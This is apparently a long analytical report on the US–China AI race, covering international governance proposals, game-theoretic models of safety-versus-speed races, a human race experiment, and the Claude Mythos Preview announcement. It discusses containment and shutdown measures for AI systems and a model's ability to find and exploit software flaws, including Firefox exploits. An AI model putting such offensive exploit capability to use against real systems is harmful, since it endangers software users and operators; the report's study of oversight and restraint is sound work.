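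Even on the favourable reading, the treaty came eight years after the paper in Udaipur. The gap between American and Chinese AI models is only months, so a limit that took eight years to agree would apply to systems nobody was still building. AI scientists have one advantage over their predecessors, because some work for the companies that make the decisions and could in principle persuade their employers without waiting for a treaty.

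British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration*, from July 2026, demands that no automated system make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also states that nobody should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt them. Several leading companies hope to automate much of their AI research, so following this limit could eventually require them to restrain themselves.

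### Safety research that rivals could share

*Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which more than 100 experts from 11 countries drew up at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. Participants came from American frontier developers and Chinese universities. They divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The document lists research problems, which are easier to agree on than prohibitions, and sets no limits on developers. No company has publicly attributed a change of plan to it.

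The United States and China need to know which problems they can safely work on together, and a list of priorities does not show this. In a 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research by asking whether joint work would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a malicious partner an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | What seems fairly safe to share | Where the danger lies |
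|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could learn how a data centre is protected, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Written procedures based on what both sides already know | States could push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A partner could use a shared computing cluster for harmful work, or tamper with it |
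| Evaluation methods | Tests for false or biased content | Tests of dangerous skills could reveal secrets or help someone develop those skills |

They judge the first two areas easier for rivals than the last two, but some projects do not fit that order. A test for biased answers requires sharing fewer secrets than an inspection of a data centre. Evaluation is most sensitive when testers try to get a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the same idea into their products. A tester who shares a better technique of this kind with a rival may be helping the rival improve its model.

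Another advantage of protocols is that the two countries can adopt the same procedure without working together. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination and distinguish it from collaboration, in which the parties pursue a goal jointly. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November could mostly be coordination, with each country applying what it learned to its own models.

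Verification matters more for restraint because it could let a developer check that a rival had paused. But there is little to share yet. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for checking how computing hardware is used are still at an early stage, and these methods would also have to withstand physical tampering. The researchers suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder for either country to hide a backdoor.

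Two of the paper's 22 authors worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and another, Bengio, helped found the series, so the team may be inclined to favour cooperation. They take the dangers of cooperation seriously but leave its benefits in each area for later research. There is no sign that the American or Chinese government has used the paper to choose what to share. Academics have also been cooperating without waiting for governments. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers publishing on AI safety, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

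### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. Its first session is set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

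The United States and China were among the 30 countries that took part in an earlier effort of this kind, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Bengio led and which was published in May 2024. The American government has since turned against the UN's version. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States against. American scientists can still serve on the panel, but it depends on what companies choose to publish, and American developers have little reason to tell it more while their government opposes it.

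Neither body can restrict a developer, and no developer has said that it changed a model or a release because of either one. The panel could still be useful if it helped Chinese and American officials accept the same account of a danger, but that would take several reports, and both governments would have to read them.

China's foreign ministry said in October 2023 that it supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai, in a speech at the World AI Conference, the country's main AI event. Scientists from the IDAIS meeting were also in town. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the premier's presence as a sign of continued high-level support for the conference.

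Li presented the organisation largely as a way to coordinate rules and give poorer countries better access to AI. Many governments would welcome that, but it does not require China to limit its own AI development, and it might help Chinese companies find customers abroad. The proposal would be better evidence of restraint if China offered to let the organisation inspect Chinese developers. The United States is unlikely to join, given Kratsios's opposition to global governance. No developer is publicly known to have changed its plans because of the proposal.

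### Military AI

The UN bodies leave military AI to other forums, most prominently a series of summits on its responsible use. The United States and China have grown less willing to endorse the summits' documents. Both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States supported a more detailed "blueprint for action", which included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither signed, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did.

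China's refusal in Seoul came about two months before Xi and Biden affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. China may therefore have objected to the forum, or to other parts of the text, more than to that principle. It has also not joined a separate declaration on military AI that the United States launched in The Hague.

At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries go ahead. A summit declaration does not solve this, since nobody can check whether an army has complied. The summits may have encouraged smaller countries to write policies on military AI. The first summit did not cause the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, since the revision came a month earlier. There is no public case of the United States or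 China giving up a military system because of the summits.

### The calls for an international body

On 21 September 2026, after a summer of AI break-ins, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, had signed it at launch. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access, and they ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

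More than 30 countries had signed the appeal by mid-October, but The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted at the start that the United States and China were missing. China's absence is a little surprising, because its foreign ministry has supported a UN-based institution for three years. China may prefer an institution of its own design, or it may not want outside evaluators testing Chinese models. The appeal remains open, so China could resolve the uncertainty by signing.

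Two days later Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, on which both powers have permanent seats. According to the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told members that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but said they were locked in a race to make them more powerful.

On 13 October about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter with a narrower plan. They want an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of significant incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Developers would initially isolate such systems from outside networks and accept independent oversight. These measures would have addressed the failure behind the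 Hugging Face break-in more directly than a general promise of safety. But isolation would also make agents harder to test realistically, because they could not use the internet.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. That is a weaker objection to the letter than it appears, because a developer can value isolating a test computer as an engineering precaution without believing that AI threatens human survival. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. But the Act does not govern what Chinese or American companies do in their laboratories at home with models they never offer in Europe.

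Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing and reporting in the Finnish-Norwegian appeal but doubts that a new central institution should organise them. He compares AI with internet security. After the Morris worm, a malicious program, disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, individual networks, industries and countries set up their own response teams, with no world authority in charge. In 1990 some of these teams formed an association to share information and coordinate across borders. Komaitis wants testing institutes to develop in the same way, with common standards so that a test in London is comparable with one in Nairobi.

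Countries can build a network gradually, and a Chinese tester could join one project without Beijing and Washington first agreeing on a treaty. A network would also make governments less dependent on a single body that a powerful member could capture or block. But a few companies control the most advanced AI, which weakens the comparison with the internet, as Komaitis partly acknowledges. Response teams in the 1990s could examine an attack on their own computers, whereas a testing institute cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets it. Washington also showed in September how easily it could interrupt even Britain's access.

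An international institution would not necessarily get better access, because the United States and China would have to grant it. The two proposals could be combined, with a network doing the tests and a small central body keeping the incident register and convening governments. Enforcement would be the most difficult part, because if a Chinese or American model crossed a threshold, the other governments could discuss it, but only the developer or its own government could stop the work.

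Some of the governments behind the September appeal soon obtained a more modest commitment from companies. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). No Chinese company signed, and neither did the American or Chinese government. The companies promised to have ways to shut their systems down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought the text was too weak.

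The criticism seems fair, since a company can build an off switch without agreeing on when to use it. There is no public evidence yet that the Paris declaration, the September appeal or the researchers' letter has led a company to delay a model. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company needed to improve security and alignment, and did not attribute the delay to an international forum.

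## Models and an experiment on what rivals do when they learn who is ahead

Besides exchanging warnings and testing methods, the United States and China each learn roughly how advanced the other's AI is, through published models, official talks or spying. It is hard to tell from events whether this makes developers more careful, because nobody can rerun the race with each side ignorant of the other's progress. Researchers have therefore used game theory to work out what self-interested players would do under fixed rules, and have run an experiment in which people raced for money.

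### A race between two states

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability, which stands for resources it can't change much during the race, such as money and skilled people. Each capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Both states know this range.

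Each state then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology will work without a disaster if that state wins. A state's performance in the race is its capability minus its level of safety, so a state with a capability of 1.2 that chooses a safety of 0.5 has a performance of 0.7.

Only the winner deploys the technology. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. With η = 0.9, a rival's safe win is worth only 0.1, which is barely better than a disaster. State A's expected payoff is:

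A's safety × chance that A wins + (1 − η) × B's safety × chance that B wins

The chance of winning depends on the two performances, kA and kB:

chance that A wins = e^(m·kA) / (e^(m·kA) + e^(m·kB))

Here m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives state A a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5, and 88 per cent when m is 10. Decisiveness is low when success depends on luck, as in early research, and high when everyone knows what needs doing. It can be low even when the prize is enormous.

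High decisiveness makes it tempting to cut corners. If two states are exactly level, one that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 52 per cent when m is 1, but to 73 per cent when m is 10. Its rival has the same temptation, and when both know they are level, each chooses a safety of 2/(mη) in the model, up to the maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, that is 0.74 when m is 3 and 0.22 when m is 10.

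### Secret and public capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. The differences are easiest to see when m is extremely high, so that the better performer is certain to win.

If capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.8 gives a safety of about 0.89, and so an 11 per cent chance of disaster. A gap of 0.3 gives a safety of about 0.33 and a 67 per cent chance of disaster.

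The leader can't be more careful because the laggard would overtake it. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The laggard could then win with a safety just under 0.2. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.2 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.05. If the leader chooses 0.33 instead, the laggard can win only by cutting its safety to about 0.03, which would gain it nothing.

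If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level without knowing whether the race is close. In the same limiting case, it sets its safety to its capability divided by 1 + η. A strong state with a capability of 1.4 picks a safety of 0.74, whatever its rival's capability. It would cut its safety to 0.11 if it learned that its rival had a capability of 1.3, but it could be completely safe if it learned that the rival had only 0.3.

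Public knowledge can therefore make the same state much more careful or much more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all possible pairs of capabilities and find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer at about m = 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 per cent chance of winning.

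The switch occurs because states that know they are close respond more to decisiveness than states that don't know. They cut safety sharply when a small advantage is likely to win the race, and raise it quickly when luck plays a larger part. At very low decisiveness, cutting corners hardly helps, so both public and private races become fully safe.

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, because a weak state that doesn't know it is weak has no reason to gamble. Governments can make little use of this finding, since they can't avoid knowing what their own laboratories have achieved.

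The average also doesn't fit Washington and Beijing's situation, because it compares publicity with secrecy before anyone knows how wide the gap is. The two governments already have a rough idea, so the effect of more precise information depends on whether it would make the race look closer or less close than they now think.

Even when the gap is wide, it is mainly the leader that becomes more cautious. In the limiting case with η = 0.9, the laggard's safety never rises above 0.1, however far behind it is. The outcome is safe only because the laggard never deploys anything.

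Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser's safety affects the risk of disaster, as when both states run dangerous tests. Each state then suffers less from its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions. With µ and η as before, safety falls from 0.80 to 0.44 if the winner's and loser's safety matter equally, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and decisiveness is extremely high. This version is probably closer to AI, because American and Chinese companies both release models regardless of who is ahead.

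### An earlier and gloomier result

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already modelled a race in which teams trade safety for speed. In their version, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. They concluded that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, and called this "the curse of too much information".

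Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model, and their results approach the earlier ones as m grows without limit. The gloomy conclusion therefore applies to the extreme case where luck plays no part, and even there it has exceptions. The table shows the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
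|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but making capabilities public is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own. Compared with private knowledge, public knowledge lowers the risk when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, but doubles it when enmity is 0.9 and µ is 3. A high µ means that differences in capability usually matter more than cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability then takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. If capabilities are public, even two strong teams will take big risks when their capabilities are close.

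Armstrong and colleagues also model races between more than two teams. With µ = 1.44, enmity of 0.9 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 49 to 73 per cent, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. A model with only two states may therefore understate the pressure on American companies, which compete with each other as well as with China.

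Lower enmity reduces the danger in all these versions, and developers may be able to lower it by agreement. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) consider a pledge by companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If each company pledged half to causes it valued as highly as its own profits, enmity would in effect fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and a leader with a gap of 0.3 would choose a safety of 0.67 instead of 0.33. But the winner might be powerful enough to break its pledge.

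### When rivals can respond to each other

In the models so far, each side chooses its level of safety once. Real developers make many decisions and can change course when they see what a rival has done. With information about its rival, a developer can also hold back as long as the rival does too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continually choose how fast to advance. Safety research progresses at a steady rate, and when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but self-interest can slow them down if it is high enough. At moderate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

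In that moderate range, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide a new model for a long time can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before a model becomes public is short enough. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Openness about unreleased models could therefore support an agreement to slow down, even if it would make a race without an agreement more dangerous.

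Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether a leading state could get a lagging one to restrain itself in exchange for knowledge. In their model, two states add to their knowledge one discovery at a time, and each new technology may cause an accident that harms both. Enough discoveries lead to "transformative AI", which rewards the first state to reach it and hurts the other.

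Under one deal researchers have studied, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

When ordinary advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up, with or without a deal. When these advances are more valuable, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and a deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one worked example, a deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather race than share. If ordinary advances are too valuable, no deal works, whatever the gap.

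Higher stakes can help the rivals reach a deal, because the leader has more to fear from a race. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in their example from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader wouldn't offer one.

Sharing knowledge can also work where paying the laggard would fail. If the leader only sent money, the gap would keep growing until the laggard could no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that expected this would refuse the deal. Some knowledge-sharing deals hold even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research.

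Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up pursuing them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The example is imperfect, since they acknowledge that some studies find states receiving civilian help became more likely to seek weapons. They also cite a scholar who argues that the United States hadn't committed itself to providing such help when it ratified the treaty.

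A deal like this seems unlikely for AI. If Chinese companies are copying American models, as Washington alleges, China is already getting knowledge without promising restraint. The deal would also require China to leave the most powerful AI to the United States. Beijing seems to have little reason to accept that in exchange for older American methods when its own companies are only months behind.

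### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race online. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. About 44 per cent came from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland, and the average age was 28.5.

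Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. Both players chose at the same time and then saw each other's moves.

Players also earned more immediately by choosing Unsafe. Each earned 2 units if both chose Unsafe and 1 unit if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6.

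The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Participants also received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work, and their total bonus from the race and a separate gambling task could reach £5.

Unsafe moves increased the chance of a setback, which only winners faced and which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The experimenters set the maximum chance at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a 60 per cent maximum, three Unsafe moves in nine rounds meant a 20 per cent chance of a setback.

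Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each under the 10 per cent maximum, 27 under the 60 per cent maximum and 7 under the 90 per cent maximum. From the second round on, participants nevertheless chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time on average. They did so 64 per cent of the time in the lowest-risk group and 56 per cent in each of the other two.

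They had some reason to be tempted, because one Unsafe move could win the whole prize by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that move carried a risk of less than 7 per cent, but both players could reason this way.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of what a player did next. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after seeing the rival choose it, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was smaller and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allowed for differences between pairs. Some of the apparent copying may therefore have come from pairs in which both players were aggressive throughout.

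The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis. In their simpler analysis of all situations combined, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers give no overall percentage for players who were behind.

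The planned comparison between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent found no difference, and players' willingness to gamble in the separate task did not predict their choices. The findings about rivals' moves and race position came from later, exploratory analyses, so they need another experiment to confirm them.

Every group saw the rival's position, so the experiment can't show whether having that information makes a race safer. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides. And how people play for a £2 prize may reveal little about how a government acts when it thinks its security is at stake.

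Still, players seem to have responded more clearly to how their rival behaved, which the capability models leave out, than to who was ahead. If developers respond similarly, evidence that a competitor is taking precautions could encourage restraint, and evidence that it is cutting corners could discourage it, but capability rankings wouldn't provide either.

AI models are not yet a good substitute for human players in such studies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from one another, and a model could recall the rules well yet lose track of the race.

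### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with episodes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

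Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States kept building for several years after it learned that it was ahead, and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Programmes already under way and other military aims may explain the continued buildup, but the researchers' model includes neither.

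The missile gap also doesn't fit two of the model's assumptions. States in the model may or may not know a rival's capability, but they can't deceive each other about it the way Khrushchev did. Building more missiles is also different from building them less safely, so the episode shows that a false belief can increase effort but gives little evidence about whether it leads engineers to skip precautions.

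Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is an example of publicity revealing a close race. Before the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch, he gave the American satellite project, Vanguard, new urgency. An American launch attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

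The American reaction fits the prediction that states hurry when they learn that a rival is close. Unlike Khrushchev's boasts, Sputnik was easy to verify, since people around the world could pick up its radio signal. But there is again little evidence about safety. The failed launch did not endanger the Soviet Union, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't confirm it.

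### Placing the US–China race in the model

The gap between American and Chinese AI is usually given in months, but the model expresses it as a fraction of the delay that full safety precautions would cause. If that delay were ten months for a leading developer, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 93-day lead that Raschka found in December 2026 would be a gap of about 0.3, and the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated in April would be 0.8. In the limiting case with η = 0.9, the chance of disaster would be 67 per cent with the shorter lead and 11 per cent with the longer one.

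These aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how long full precautions would take and both leads come from released models. But they show that the uncertainty about the gap is large enough to change the answer. Developers could reduce that uncertainty by recording how much time safety work adds to each model and by letting testers compare unreleased systems.

Decisiveness is harder to measure. Researchers could look at how often the developer ahead at one date was also first to reach the next important capability. The unbroken American lead since 2023 suggests that whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead. But nobody has agreed on what would count as winning. If China can match each American advance a few months later, there may be no single point at which one side wins, and the model would fit poorly.

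A government's beliefs about decisiveness also determine how it behaves. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides still published important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the United States put far more money into building one. Documents and interviews might show whether American and Chinese officials are now similarly confident about advanced AI.

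Enmity depends on what each government thinks it would lose if the other won the race. The models give both sides the same enmity, but Washington and Beijing may see the stakes differently. The models also assume that a disaster is no worse than the worst possible defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and lets each state either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In some less extreme cases, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Private conversations between officials might reveal more about these fears than any test of a model could.

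Finally, someone would have to establish what each side knows. Because the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are not, Washington can probably learn more about its rival's released models than Beijing can. None of the three situations that Emery-Xu and colleagues compare has this imbalance. What each side knows can also change suddenly if a developer warns the public about a dangerous new model, because rivals learn from the warning how far the developer has got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) addresses this problem.

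## The Claude Mythos Preview warning and how a rival may read it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave early access to organisations that look after important software. The company was warning defenders that they had urgent work to do, but it also revealed to rivals that it had built something they probably hadn't.

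### The leak, the warning and Project Glasswing

Rivals had heard about the model 12 days earlier. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had mistakenly left a draft announcement in a public data store. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A few customers were already testing it, but most defenders had to wait until 7 April for anything they could use.

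Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing to use the model for defence, letting other organisations search their own systems for flaws with it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, and said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

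In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained how they had found the flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a demonstration. A second copy of the model then checked whether the flaw was real and important. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working exploits, meaning code that turns a flaw into an attack. Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

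Software developers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws by then, so Carlini and colleagues kept the details of most of them secret. For some, they published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a hidden document. Once the document is released, anyone can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can work out the document from the hash alone. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Until then, outsiders could be sure that Anthropic had written something down by 7 April, but they could not check whether it was true.

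Other evidence was easier to check. Developers had already fixed a few of the flaws, so Anthropic could describe those in full. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it "a step up over previous frontier models", according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Defenders acted on the warning. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. They had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

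Anthropic also gave up sales, since it could have offered the model to anyone willing to pay. How many is less clear, because the leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. Glasswing members would also have to pay for the model once their free use ran out.

### How governments and rivals responded

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported.

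On 14 April, a week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme, begun in February, that gives verified security specialists access to models with fewer restrictions. Those who passed the strictest checks could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic, but the software developer Simon Willison took the new model to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos" (Willison (2026)).

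Willison may be right, but the dates don't prove it. OpenAI had 19 days between the leak and its announcement, which might have been enough to adapt an existing model. But it also said it was preparing for more capable models due within months, so it could have planned the expansion long before. Even if OpenAI hurried, giving defenders better tools is different from training a more powerful model sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that OpenAI was about six months from a comparable model, but nobody outside the company knows whether it changed that schedule.

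Few commentators in China doubted Anthropic's claims, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which collected their reactions in April. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried that Glasswing had excluded Chinese companies completely. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same software as American ones. The analysts expected that Chinese security firms would have to find and fix the flaws on their own, which would leave these organisations exposed for longer.

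The Chinese security company 360 made the most explicit connection between Mythos and its own work. In June it presented one AI tool for finding flaws and another for defending against attacks. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others", according to Quartz (2026). The Decoder reported that Zhou put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 per cent behind the best Western ones and said that China could not wait for its models to catch up. 360 was trying to make up the difference by combining existing models with security expertise and automated tools.

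360 had probably started the work before it could have learned much about Mythos, so it may not have sped up in response. According to SecurityWeek, it had already made claims about its AI in the weeks around Anthropic's announcement. It also had a commercial reason to mention the American model, since customers abroad couldn't buy it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that 360 and the Japanese company Sakana AI both launched alternatives while the US government was restricting Anthropic's later models.

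The Chinese government's response is harder to follow. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about tightening access to advanced AI. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials privately feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reported that officials also asked why Anthropic had denied China access for ordinary purposes and considered drawing up a list of countermeasures. The warning was meant to help defenders, but it therefore also gave Beijing a reason to feel threatened.

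No public record shows that any of these companies brought forward a training run because of the warning. Proving that one did would take internal schedules from before 26 March and after 7 April, and even then the company might have changed its plans because of the leak rather than the warning. Many developers also felt they had to race anyway. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he slowed down, other companies would still build the models. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying he therefore had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

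### What a rival can infer from a warning

Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China tried to explain how a warning could speed up a rival even if it contained only proof of a danger. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, published in November 2026, Laboratory A tests a model and may find proof of a dangerous capability. A knows whether its own research is advanced, but its rival, Laboratory B, doesn't know how advanced A's research is. If A publishes a warning, defenders take precautions. B then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit.

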